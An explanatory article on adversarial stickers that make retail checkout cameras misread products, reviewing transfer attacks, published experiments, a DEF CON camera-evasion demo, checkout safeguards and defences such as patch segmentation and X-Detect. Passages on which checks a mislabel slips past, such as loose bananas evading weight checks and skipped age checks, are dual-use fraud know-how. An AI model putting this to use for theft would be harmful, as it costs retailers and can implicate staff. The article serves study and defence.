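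Researchers have developed several tests that fall between these extremes. According to *AdvScene* (2026), the REAP benchmark inserts patches into real driving pictures with matching perspective and lighting. Simulators can repeat a test under many controlled conditions, but their scenes may not match any real place. *AdvScene* instead reconstructs a real scene from photographs and varies the conditions inside it. A retailer could in principle do the same for one camera and one shelf, if the reconstruction included the curve and shine of the bottles.

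## What the attacker has to know about the model

Most of the success rates for printed patches so far come from attackers who could look inside the model, whereas a shopper has no copy of the shop's model. Na and colleagues trained the mock shop's detectors themselves, and the plastic turtle's makers chose a classifier they could inspect.

Hofman and colleagues sort attackers into four grades by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture, meaning the exact arrangement of layers, but not the trained parameters. A model-specific attacker knows only the algorithm, for example that the shop uses some version of Faster R-CNN. A model-agnostic attacker knows nothing about the model.

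The grades of access leave out what an attacker could learn by querying the model. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient for every colour value in the patch with one backward pass. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values, so an attacker who sees only the model's scores and changes one value at a time would need 30,000 queries for a single step of the search. Better methods need far fewer. Wei and colleagues used several hundred queries per picture, but they searched only for a position and an angle.

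A shopper usually sees a product name and no scores. Most small changes to the pattern would not change that name, so the attacker would learn nothing from most tries, and each would take a new printout and another pass in front of the camera. A more practical approach is to compute the patch on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the shop's model. Na and colleagues' shadow attack combines the two approaches by querying the shop's model and training the surrogate on its answers.

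### Why a patch can work on a model it was not made for

Researchers found early on that inputs computed on one network can mislead another whose architecture and parameters are unknown to the attacker, as *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* recounts. A linear model with four inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the surrogate's weights for banana are 2, −1, 1 and −2. The attacker changes each input by 0.5, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The raw number for banana rises by

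0.5 * (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 3

Now suppose the shop's model has the weights 1, −2, −1 and −1. Their signs agree with the surrogate's for three of the four inputs, and the same change raises banana by

0.5 * (1 + 2 − 1 + 1) = 1.5

Half of the effect has transferred. If the two sets of weights were unrelated, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

Nobody can match the parameters of two large networks one by one, but their gradients can be compared at each pixel of the same picture. These gradients are more likely to be similar if the networks learned from similar pictures or have similar layers.

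Attackers can make a patch work on several surrogates at once, as Brown and colleagues did with five classifiers. This favours patterns that many networks respond to over those that exploit one network's weaknesses. *Localized Query Attack* also mentions a method by Huang and colleagues that gets a similar effect from a single surrogate by using varied versions of it during the search.

### Why a chosen label transfers less well

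A patch that loses part of its effect may still produce a wrong label, but often not the one the attacker chose. Suppose the surrogate and the shop's model both give a bottle raw scores of 8 for wine, 6.5 for vinegar and 2 for banana. On the surrogate, the patch lowers the wine score by 5 and raises the banana score by 8. The table shows the results on the shop's model if only part of that effect transfers.

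| Share of the effect that transfers | Wine | Vinegar | Banana | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 6.5 | 10 | banana |
| 60% | 5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | banana |
| 40% | 6 | 6.5 | 5.2 | vinegar |
| 20% | 7 | 6.5 | 3.6 | wine |

Any transfer above 30% gives a wrong label, because wine then drops below vinegar. To get "banana", the attacker needs more than 56%.

In practice, a second model may respond to the patch both less strongly and differently, raising the score of some third product instead of the banana. An untargeted attack still succeeds in that case, since any of the 199 wrong labels in a shop with 200 products counts as a success, but a targeted attack fails because it needs one particular label. Na and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their altering patches almost never produced the chosen label on a detector other than the one they were computed on.

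An attacker who would accept any cheap product falls between the two. If vinegar is cheap enough, a transfer rate of just over 30% is enough for this attacker.

### Seventeen patches in a shopping cart

Hofman and colleagues allowed that looser goal in their smart shopping cart. They collected 2,200 pictures of 20 supermarket products with the cart's two webcams and used 1,600 of them for training. They computed the patches from pictures of cheap products, with 15 pictures per product for each patch. They made some patches with DPatch and others with a targeted version of Lee and Kolter's method. During the search, the program rotated the patches at random and varied the brightness from 0.8 to 1.6 times the original.

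The team made 17 patches, stuck them on expensive products and recorded 1,700 videos of those products going into the cart.

The researchers computed every patch on one Faster R-CNN detector, then represented less knowledgeable attackers by testing the same patches on other models. For the second grade, they trained three more copies of the same architecture from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. For the lowest grade, they used three other detectors, Cascade R-CNN, Cascade RPN and YOLOv3. The table also includes their digital test with the apple and banana patches, which used other models and ordinary photographs.

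| What the attacker knows | Printed patches in the cart | Patches pasted into pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 80% | 95% |
| The architecture | 74% | not tested |
| The algorithm | 33% | 35% |
| Nothing | 28% | 52% |

In the cart, the attacker lost only 6 percentage points by not knowing the model's parameters, and another 41 by not knowing its architecture. An attacker who could find out the exact architecture of a shop's detector would therefore seem to have most of the information needed.

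The 74% is probably too optimistic for a real shopper. The paper describes only one set of training pictures for the cart, so the copies and the surrogate were apparently trained on the same photographs, taken by the same cameras. Someone outside the company would have to take their own photographs of the products and guess which products the shop's model was trained to recognize. The 33% and the 28% are probably too optimistic for the same reason.

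Hofman and colleagues conclude that success falls as the attacker's knowledge falls. Their digital test doesn't fit this, because the patches did better against "unknown" models (52%) than against models that used a known algorithm (35%). This is probably because the grades describe what the attacker knows, not how similar the models are. The two unknown models, Cascade R-CNN and Grid R-CNN, were built on the same ResNet-50 network as the surrogate. Of the three models with the known algorithm, one had a deeper network, ResNet-101, and the other two came from a different software implementation. An attacker who knows nothing about the shop's model may therefore still choose a similar surrogate by chance.

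This also makes the 28% hard to interpret. Cascade R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN, and Cascade RPN belongs to the same family of detectors that propose regions first. Only YOLOv3 works in a clearly different way. If the 28% is an average over the three, it could come from a 42% success rate on each of the two relatives and 0% on YOLOv3. That result would be much closer to the low transfer rates Na and colleagues found from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5.

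Each patch appeared in about 100 of the 1,700 videos on average, but videos of the same patch are not independent. The overall rates don't show whether a few effective patches account for most of the successes. The researchers noticed that success depended on the angle, the size of the patch and how fast the customer put the product into the cart. They recorded an equal number of videos without patches for comparison, but the paper mentions none with a plain sticker of the same size.

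Despite these reservations, the cart test is the best evidence that an attacker who has not seen the model can use a printed sticker to make it misread an expensive product as a cheap one. The test does not show how often a sticker could produce one particular label.

### A patch against 200 products

In an earlier retail study, *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted one patch that would make a classifier misread almost any product, without choosing which wrong label it would give. (This is a different team from the one behind DPatch.) They point out that fruit and chocolates often already carry stickers and tags, so one more might not attract attention.

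The experiment used RPC, a public collection of 83,739 pictures of 200 grocery products. The model under attack was ResNet-152, a deeper version of the ResNet-50 described earlier. The patch covered 32 by 32 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, about 0.4% of its area.

The first of the method's two stages produces a starting pattern from "hard examples", pictures that are difficult for the model to classify. The team ran the model on its own training pictures and kept 200 that it had labelled wrongly and with the lowest confidence. A slight change is often enough to move such a picture from one class to another, and the researchers hoped that its textures would help make the model misclassify other products too.

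To combine the textures of many pictures, the program needs a measure that ignores where things are. For each pair of filters in a layer of the network, it multiplies their responses at every position and adds up the products. If one filter responds with 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another with 1, 3 and 2, the result is

1 * 1 + 0 * 3 + 2 * 2 = 5

Shuffling the three positions leaves the sum at 5, so the sum shows which details occur together but not where. The table of all these sums is called a Gram matrix. The program adjusts a new picture to bring its Gram matrix close to those of the hard examples and to make the model as unsure as possible about the picture's class. It then keeps only the pixels that influence the model most, and these become the starting pattern.

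The second stage computes the patch itself. A universal patch normally needs thousands of product photographs. The team replaced them with prototypes, artificial pictures that the program makes by asking the model what a class looks like at its most typical. For milk, it starts with some picture and changes the pixels to make this number as small as possible:

average over other classes c of max(0, 10 − S(milk) + S(c))

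S is the raw score for a class. If milk scores 12 and juice scores 5, juice adds 10 − 12 + 5 = 3 to the total. A class that scores 1 adds nothing, because milk already leads it by more than 10. When milk leads every other class by at least 10, the total is zero and the prototype is finished.

The program pastes the patch onto these prototypes, with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and some distortion, and minimises

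(score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

If the milk score is 0.8 and the highest other score is 0.1, subtracting the second from the first gives 0.7. If the patch changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.6, the result is −0.4 and the label is wrong. The formula works with any wrong class, so the search can use whichever is easiest to reach.

The patch reduced ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which its first answer is correct, to 5.42%. Three older methods left it between 19.78% and 38.89%. The starting pattern made a large difference. Accuracy was 17.67% when the same search began with a white square and 18.96% when it began with random noise.

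The main benefit of prototypes is that an attacker who has the model needs fewer product photographs. A patch computed on 1,000 prototypes reduced accuracy to 6.51%, about the same as one computed on 2,000 product photographs (6.57%), while 10,000 photographs gave 5.40%. But making prototypes requires full access to the model, and the hard examples came from the training pictures, neither of which a shopper would have.

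The researchers also computed a patch using only 100 of the 200 products. When they tested it on products they hadn't used to compute it, the system's accuracy was still only 7.23%, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't seem to need pictures of the particular bottle.

### How far the grocery patch transferred

Liu and colleagues then tried the patches made using ResNet-152 on three other classifiers. The figures are the classifiers' top-1 accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. RP2 is the method used for the 2017 stop signs, and PS-GAN makes patches that resemble scrawls.

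| Model under attack | Toaster-patch method | RP2 | PS-GAN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 56.19% | 73.52% | 51.26% | 22.24% |
| AlexNet | 51.11% | 68.27% | 49.39% | 31.68% |
| VGG-16 | 73.82% | 81.25% | 74.69% | 73.72% |

The patch still worked well on ResNet-101, a shallower version of the model it was computed on. On VGG-16, the new method did no better than the 2017 method. The table has no row for pictures without a patch, so it doesn't show how many of VGG-16's remaining errors the patch caused.

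One of the team's side experiments gives more insight than the main results into why patches transfer between models. They removed the texture term from the first stage and kept only the term that makes the model unsure. On ResNet-152, the original model, accuracy barely changed (5.47% instead of 5.42%). On two of the other models the patch became much weaker, with accuracy rising from 22.24% to 61.82% on ResNet-101 and from 31.68% to 49.42% on AlexNet. On VGG-16, accuracy rose only from 73.72% to 75.21%. The textures apparently added little to the attack on the original model but helped it work on ResNet-101 and AlexNet. Given the objections that Burgert and colleagues raised, it is unclear whether those models were responding to texture in the strict sense.

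To improve transfer further, the team developed a later version in *Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). They kept the textures and added an attack on the model's "attention", which here means roughly the areas highlighted in the heat maps described earlier, not the mechanism inside a transformer. Different models tend to focus on similar areas of the same picture, so a patch that disturbs this shared pattern should affect many of them. The researchers report better results than earlier methods against both known and unknown models. The patch is still meant to cause errors across many products, not to produce one chosen label.

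### Printed patches and two shopping services

Liu and colleagues ran a physical test on Taobao and JD, two of the world's largest online shopping platforms, which can recognise a product in a customer's photograph. They photographed four products from five angles and at four distances, from 30 centimetres to one metre, taking 80 pictures in all. They then printed their patches on an office laser printer, stuck them on the products and took the photographs again. This table gives the number of correct answers out of 80, calculated from the paper's percentages.

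| Sticker on the product | Taobao | JD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| Toaster-patch method | 53 (66.25%) | 58 (72.5%) |
| RP2 | 49 (61.25%) | 55 (68.75%) |
| PS-GAN | 53 (66.25%) | 51 (63.75%) |
| New method | 45 (56.25%) | 44 (55%) |

The attackers did not have these services' parameters or training pictures, and they computed the patches on a model with only 200 grocery classes. In this respect, the test is closer to a shopper's position than the cart test is. In a further test with four products outside those 200 classes, Taobao recognised 65.63% of 64 photographs with a patch.

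The errors would have been of little use to a thief. Taobao identified a carton of milk as "decorations", and JD identified a plastic cup as aluminium foil. Nobody had chosen these labels, so the experiment is evidence that a sticker can make a commercial system misread a product, but not that it can make wine register as a banana.

It is also unclear how much the computed pattern contributed. The team tested a plain white patch in the digital experiments but reports none for the photographs, and a sticker on a milk carton may cover something the service needs to identify the product. As a rough comparison, the new patch caused between 4 and 8 more errors than the older patches on Taobao, and between 7 and 14 more on JD. The rest of the drop in accuracy could come from any conspicuous sticker, or from features that all four patterns shared. With only four products, one that is easy to misread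 can account for much of the result.

A shopping service is also an imperfect substitute for a checkout. It chooses from an enormous catalogue, so it can give an answer like "decorations", while a checkout model chooses only from the shop's own stock. On the other hand, the service received a sharp photograph of a single product. Both companies have also had six years since then to change their models.

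### A wrapped car in Las Vegas

The most widely reported recent test on a commercial camera outside retail took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2026. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist, covered a Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern and drove it past a Flock Safety camera. Thousands of American police agencies use the company's cameras, which record the number plate, make, colour and type of passing vehicles. According to Swearingen's project, noRecognition, the camera recorded video of the car but raised no alert. This is a hiding attack, in the terms used for shop detectors.

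The news coverage made the result sound broader than it was. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reported Swearingen's statement that his patterns had defeated eleven surveillance algorithms. But Centrum.cz points out that, by the project's own account, no single pattern reliably fools all eleven. Both statements can be true if different patterns beat different models.

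The project's published scores are also digital. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* explains that they come from simulated printing and filming, with full access to the models' parameters. The project reports 31.7 million trials. Its best result on a detector extracted from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7%), and it reports 90% on YOLOv5. These white-box results are little evidence of how well one pattern transfers.

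The physical evidence comes from very few runs. Centrum.cz describes the public demonstration as one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. The YouTube channel Donut Media, which had helped wrap the car, later filmed another test with noRecognition. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle when the car had no wrap. With the pattern on the bodywork, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

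According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. If that is correct, the pattern had to lower the confidence by little more than 15 percentage points. The pattern would have to lower it by more than 65 points to hide the same car from a detector with a 25% threshold. A pattern that works on one commercial camera may therefore fail on another, partly because of a setting that the attacker can't see.

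In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that, without serious testing, there is no reason to trust clothing sold to confuse face recognition. His argument also applies to noRecognition's shirts, and neither test of the car would meet his standard.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret because camera operators could use them to retrain their models. Shops also have reasons to retrain that are unrelated to adversarial patches. Hofman and colleagues note that retailers add new products every day. A model that has to learn these from pictures gets new parameters each time, so an attacker who once had full access would drop one grade, still knowing the architecture but not the current parameters. The 74% success rate in the cart suggests that a patch could still work after retraining,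 although the copies in that test had the same 20 products to recognise, while a retrained shop model would also have new ones.

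## When a wrong label becomes a wrong bill

A shop loses money only if the wrong label reaches the bill, and none of the three retail studies measured how often that happens. Liu and colleagues counted results by photograph, Na and colleagues by video frame, and Hofman and colleagues by whole video.

### From frames to purchases

A photograph gives the model one chance to be wrong. A shop camera that runs at 30 frames a second takes 15 pictures in the half second a customer might need to put a bottle in a cart, and the software has to turn 15 answers into one. A simple rule is a majority vote, which bills a product if at least 8 of the 15 frames carry its label. If every frame has the same chance p of coming out as "banana", independently of the others, the chance that "banana" wins is

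sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) * p^k * (1 − p)^(15 − k)

C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k frames out of 15. For k = 8 there are 6,435 ways, and with p = 0.1 each has a probability of 0.1^8 * 0.9^7, or about 4.8 in a billion. The product is about 3 in 100,000, and the terms for 9 to 15 frames add very little. With p = 0.6, "banana" wins the vote about 79 times in 100. Voting therefore almost always defeats a patch that works in 10% of frames, roughly the average for printed altering patches in the mock shop, but it makes a patch that works in 60% of frames more likely to succeed.

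Real frames are not independent. If the bottle lies with the sticker facing down, the attack fails in all 15 frames, and if a lamp reflects off the sticker, the glare may spoil the attack in most of them. In the extreme case, every frame of a purchase gives the same result and the vote changes nothing. The table shows how often "banana" wins when frames are independent and when they all give the same result.

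| Success per frame | Frames independent | All frames of a purchase alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 80% |

The actual risk probably lies somewhere between the two columns. For a weak patch, that range runs from negligible to one purchase in ten. The mock shop's 10% is an average, and a vote would offer much less protection for some target classes.

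The bill also depends on the exact rule for combining frames. An altering patch often makes the detector output nothing. Suppose it outputs nothing for 9 of the 15 frames, "banana" for 4 and "wine" for 2. Under a rule that requires 8 frames, neither product goes on the bill. If the software ignores empty frames, "banana" wins by 4 to 2. If it bills every product it detects at least once, a patch that produces "banana" in 10% of frames adds a banana to 79% of purchases (1 − 0.9^15, assuming independent frames). In the example above, however, the two "wine" frames would put the wine on the bill too.

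The attack's success rates in the smart cart, 80% to 28%, are per video. A video is closer to a purchase than a single frame is, because it covers the whole movement of one product into the cart. However, the paper's main text doesn't state how many frames needed the wrong label for a video to count as a success, and the cart produced no bill to check against a barcode or scale.

### Barcodes and scales

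At an ordinary self-checkout, a scanned barcode sets the price regardless of the sticker. The sticker can only keep the camera system from flagging a mismatch when a customer skips the scan and enters a different product.

Many tills also compare each product's weight with an expected weight. This works well for packaged goods, which weigh nearly the same every time. Hofman and colleagues use the example of wine mislabelled as milk. A full bottle of wine weighs about 1.3 kilograms and a one-litre carton of milk about 1.06, so the bottle would be about 240 grams too heavy. If the wrong label were a packet of crisps, the difference would be more than a kilogram.

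Loose bananas have no expected weight because the shop sells them by the kilogram. A weight of 1.3 kilograms is ordinary, about seven bananas, so the weight check can't catch the wrong label. Loose produce is the only group of cheap products for which this is true, so in this respect "banana" is a better target than "milk".

A shop could close part of this gap by checking the weight against the number of items detected. If an object detector draws a single box labelled "banana" around something that weighs 1.3 kilograms, either the box contains a whole bunch or the label is wrong. A shop that sells bananas singly could compare the measured weight with the expected weight of one banana, which the bottle exceeds several times over.

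### Cameras, shelves and age checks

A second camera makes the attack harder because the bottle is round. If two distant cameras face opposite sides of a typical wine bottle, a sticker 50 millimetres wide is completely hidden from one whenever the other sees all of it. Suppose the first camera's image scores 0.7 for banana and 0.2 for wine, while the second's, which shows only plain glass and the back label, scores 0.9 for wine and 0 for banana. If the software adds up the scores, it picks wine by 1.1 to 0.7, but if it uses only the camera with the best view of the printed side, it picks banana. Hofman and colleagues built a cart with two cameras but don't report how often the two gave different results.

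In an unmanned store, a product's position on the shelves also helps identify it, since a customer who reaches into the wine shelf has probably taken wine. But goods sometimes end up in the wrong place, so a system can't rely on position alone. In a 2023 account of Just Walk Out, its technology for shops without checkouts, Amazon explains that the system adjusts when a customer returns an item to the wrong shelf and alerts an attendant to move it back. To do this, the system must sometimes rely on the image over the shelf plan. A bottle of wine misread as a banana could then pass as a misplaced banana, though the system might also alert an attendant.

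An age check at the till can't correct a wrong label, because the label triggers the check. Where the law sets a minimum age for buying alcohol, a till normally stops and calls a member of staff once it registers wine. If the sticker makes it register bananas instead, the age check may not happen. An age check at the entrance to the alcohol section doesn't have this weakness.

### Staff who watch the video

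A person who looks at the recording would see a bottle with an odd sticker on it, so the protection depends on how many purchases people review. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which draws on reporting by The Information, reports about 700 reviews per 1,000 sales for Just Walk Out in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed. Amazon says the share of sales needing review has since fallen.

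If staff reviewed a random 5% of purchases, a single theft would escape review 95% of the time, but twenty thefts by the same person would all escape only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Hofman and colleagues make a similar point about automatic detection, since someone who goes to the trouble of making a patch would probably use it more than once.

But a system is more likely to send human reviewers its low-confidence cases than a random sample, and a successful patch can produce a wrong label with high confidence. A shop also can't treat every odd result as theft. Hofman and colleagues assume that most customers would never use a patch and that a wrongly accused customer won't come back.

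### What shops rely on in 2025 and 2026

The most common arrangement is still a self-checkout with a camera as a second check. *Tesco rolls out AI-powered 'VAR' cameras at self-checkouts to curb theft* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers one such system at Tesco, a large British supermarket chain. The monitor lists the system's tasks as recognising objects and detecting unusual events.

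Amazon's smart cart, the Dash Cart, shows customers their bill as they shop. It replaced Just Walk Out in most of the company's Fresh supermarkets, and Amazon presented the cart as its system for groceries and Just Walk Out as its system for smaller shops. Customers can use the live bill to correct mistakes, but someone trying to cheat can also use it to see which label the system chose.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon would close its 15 remaining Go stores and 57 Fresh stores, the shops where it had introduced these systems. But the technology has spread to other companies' premises, including stadiums and hospitals. Amazon counted more than 85 such locations in 2023 and more than 360, in five countries, by January 2026. Over the previous year, these locations had processed 36.7 million items in 17.7 million shopping sessions, or about two items per session. The system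 at a stadium stand where people buy a drink and a snack may have no "banana" label.

Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* lists four inputs: a three-dimensional map of the store, the product catalogue, overhead cameras, and weight sensors for extra precision with small items. A wine bottle is not small, so the weight sensors may not cover it. Some shops instead use lanes that read a radio tag (RFID) on every product. A printed pattern doesn't affect the tags, but Amazon recommends these lanes mainly for clothing and other soft goods, and cameras for packaged snacks and drinks.

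### Did Amazon switch to ordinary cameras in 2023?

Na and colleagues motivate their study partly by stating that Amazon replaced depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary colour cameras in 2023 to save money, but they give no source for this. The sentence before it cites Isidore's 2023 CNN article, *Amazon closing some of its cashier-free stores*, which is about the closure of eight of 29 Go stores and doesn't mention sensors.

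The statement is wrong about the weight sensors. Amazon's 2023 account says the system combines the cameras with load cells in the shelves, especially for products such as chewing gum and lipstick. In July 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Jon Jenkins, the Amazon executive then in charge of the technology, listing camera video and weight signals from the shelves among the system's inputs. Amazon also calls weight sensors a crucial component in an article about its test laboratory. It is harder to tell whether the company gave up depth cameras, since the 2023 account mentions only "specialized cameras" on the ceiling.

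The move that Na and colleagues describe did come, but later. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology*, an undated post that looks back on 2024, presents a new model that uses only cameras. Amazon says it performs as well as the older combination of cameras and weight sensors, and sometimes better, but the post doesn't give accuracy figures or the number of shops that have the new model.

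The new system is very different from the detectors in the retail studies. It converts video from many cameras, the store map and catalogue pictures into an internal representation that a language model uses to work out the receipt. In simple cases, it directly predicts the time, place, product and quantity. When something blocks the view, a customer repeatedly picks up and returns goods, or several small products look alike, it switches to a slower mode in which it can zoom in, follow an object or search earlier video.

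This probably makes a sticker computed on an ordinary detector less effective, because the cameras may have captured the bottle before the sticker came into view, and the sticker would have to work on a different kind of model. But a confident wrong label isn't among the listed reasons for switching to the slower mode, and a purely camera-based system has no scale to check the label against the bottle's weight. None of the three retail studies tested anything like this, so both effects are guesses. Gérard Medioni, who led the research team behind Just Walk Out, said in 2023 that the system may do badly with events it has never encountered. He was talking about rare shopping situations in general, but a bottle with an adversarial sticker would be one.

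### No recorded theft

Web searches found no documented case of anyone using an adversarial sticker to steal from a shop. The searches did not cover court records or non-English press, so a case could exist there.

Incident databases do list other failures of retail AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry on false alarms from Walmart's theft detection at self-checkouts. The OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) describes how a British supermarket threw out a customer after a wrong match. Errors like these hurt people who then have good reason to complain. A customer who pays for bananas and takes home wine won't report it, so such a theft would enter these databases only if the shop, the police or a court disclosed it.

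Retailers and their suppliers describe much simpler methods. Hanwha Vision, which makes security cameras, lists seven common ones:

- switching barcodes
- skipping items
- the banana trick
- manipulating the scale
- receipt fraud
- payment fraud
- exploiting the timing of a transaction

None of these methods requires a computed pattern. The company says barcode switching is hard to catch, partly because staff who look after several lanes can't check every scan. In March 2026, the Loss Prevention Research Council, which studies shop theft, drew attention to press coverage of a shopper who had allegedly stolen $10,000 with the help of 40 checkout cheats (LPRC's *SCAN SCAM Stores deploy ‘real-time’ method to fight theft* (2026)).

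One explanation for the silence is that the attack isn't worth the effort. Suppose the wine costs €15 and the shopper pays €2 for 1.3 kilograms of bananas, saving €13. In the cart, attackers who knew nothing about the model succeeded in 28% of videos, counting any cheap product as a success. Even at that rate, the average saving would be only €3.64 per attempt, not including the work of making the patch. Keying in the code for bananas saves the full €13 whenever nobody notices. In a Just Walk Out shop, customers also have to identify themselves with a payment card or something similar, which gives investigators a lead.

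The other explanation is that such thefts happen and nobody recognises them. At the next stock count, the shop would be one bottle short and have 1.3 kilograms more bananas than its records show. The missing bottle would look like any other theft, and spoiled fruit and weighing errors would hide the small surplus of bananas. A failed attempt may leave even less evidence, because the customer pays for the wine. Amazon reports that shopper theft caused an average inventory loss of less than 1% in Just Walk Out shops that followed its operating rules between June 2024 and May 2025. If accurate, that figure limits how common any form of theft can be in those shops, but a few dozen sticker thefts would not noticeably change it.

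The first explanation is more convincing for now. A thief at a self-checkout has easier methods, and only a few shops so far rely on a camera's label alone to set the price. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about those few shops. Customers there don't scan barcodes or key in codes, so they can't use two of the easiest frauds on Hanwha Vision's list.

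## Detecting or cancelling the sticker

Barcodes and scales can expose a wrong label, but a shop that bills from the camera alone needs a defence that works on the picture. Some defences raise an alarm when a picture seems to contain a patch, so that staff can check. Others try to label the product correctly despite the patch.

### Finding the patch and erasing it

The most direct defence finds the patch, blacks it out and passes the rest to the detector. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) does this in two steps. First, a separate network called a patch segmenter scores how likely each pixel is to belong to a patch and marks those that score above 0.5. The team trained the segmenter on 55,000 pictures with patches pasted in.

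The segmenter may miss part of a patch, and the remaining pixels could still mislead the detector, so the second step completes the shape. Suppose the patch is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and the segmenter marks 80 of its 100 pixels and nothing else. The program compares the marked area with every possible square of that size and computes

(pixels on which the two differ) / (pixels in the square)

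For the true square the result is 20 / 100 = 0.2. The program blacks out every square whose result is at or below a set limit, say 0.25. This removes the whole patch, including the 20 pixels the segmenter missed, and perhaps a thin margin of the real picture. The step provably covers the patch as long as the segmenter's error stays within the limit and the patch's shape and size are among the program's options. However, the segmenter's error is not guaranteed to stay that small.

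The team tested the method on 1,000 COCO pictures with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. The table gives the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector. The last column shows the results for an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computed the patch with knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | No patch | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
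| Spatial smoothing | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Smoothing only high-contrast areas | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| Training the detector on patched pictures | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

The three methods that compress or smooth the picture are hardly better than no defence when the attacker takes them into account, though they look useful when the attacker does not. Segment and Complete loses only one point under the same conditions. Most of its robustness comes from how the team trained the segmenter. Trained only on ready-made patches, it reached 18.7% under adaptive attack. Training it on patches computed to escape it as well raised the figure to 40.5%, and shape completion added the rest.

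The evidence from printed patches is weaker. On 138 photographs from the *APRICOT* collection, the method cut the number in which the detector reported the target class from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches had been computed on other models and rarely worked even without a defence, so this test gives little evidence of how well the method works against a strong printed patch.

This method is particularly difficult to use in shops, because packaging is full of small, bright, dense patterns, and a segmenter may mistake a wine label for a patch. The version that Hofman and colleagues built for their smart cart flagged only 40% of the videos with successful full-access patches, but also 32% of the videos without any patch. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because they were promoting a rival defence and used a method designed to repair pictures as an alarm. Even a perfect erasure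 leaves a black square where the sticker was. If the sticker covered the wine's label, the detector must recognise the bottle from what remains, as it would with a blank sticker.

### Teaching the detector to recognise patches

A shop could instead train its detector to recognise patches as one more kind of object. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes Ad-YOLO, a version of YOLOv2 with an added "patch" class. For each candidate box, Ad-YOLO outputs 26 numbers, compared with 25 for YOLOv2 with 20 classes. The rest of the network keeps its structure, so the defence adds almost no computing time. Ad-YOLO can report a person and a patch in the same place because YOLOv2 already handles overlapping objects.

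To collect patches, the team attacked YOLOv2, retrained it on pictures containing the resulting patches, and attacked it again, for three rounds of retraining. This produced 200 patches. They used 160 to train Ad-YOLO and kept 40 for testing.

The patches were the kind people wear on their chests to hide from a camera. Average precision, the single-class equivalent of mAP, measured how well the detectors found people. Without patches, YOLOv2 scored 88.13% and Ad-YOLO 86.91%. When the team used full access to each detector to compute a new patch against it, YOLOv2 fell to 33.93% and Ad-YOLO only to 80.31%. Ad-YOLO's extra class did little harm to the detection of other objects. For bottles, one of the 20 classes, average precision fell from 51.12% to 50.19%.

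The main objection is that a detector trained this way learns what its training patches look like. All 200 patches came from one attack method, and Ji and colleagues note that patches computed on the same model differ little from one another, so the 40 test patches probably resembled those Ad-YOLO was trained on. Hofman and colleagues found that their version of Ad-YOLO caught just 13% of successful full-access attacks on the smart cart, where the patches changed labels instead of hiding people.

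Developers can also train on patched pictures without adding a class, so that the detector learns to identify the real objects despite the patch. As the table above shows, this training lowered the detector's mAP on clean pictures by almost nine points and raised it under attack by only about four. Each pass through the COCO pictures also took 32 hours on ten graphics processors, which is awkward for a retailer that keeps adding products.

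### Asking a second recogniser

Hofman and colleagues based their defence, X-Detect, on the idea that an attacker computes a patch for one particular chain of software, so a recogniser that works differently may still identify the wine. X-Detect has two ways of producing its own label for the main object in view. It compares this label with the one from the shop's detector and raises an alarm if they differ.

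One of X-Detect's methods cuts out the object and compares it with stored photographs. A segmentation model traces the outline of the bottle and removes the background. The team expected this to work on patched products because patches that change a label usually leave the outline alone. An older technique called SIFT then finds key points, which are small details such as the corner of a letter, and describes each by how brightness changes around it. X-Detect stores ten photographs of each product and counts how many key points the object shares with each one. It then picks the product that appears most often among the seven best matches. If five of them show the wine and two show vinegar, it classifies the object as wine, and it raises an alarm if the original detector classified it as a banana. A computed banana pattern does little to make the bottle match the banana photographs, since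 the pattern doesn't have to share any details with them.

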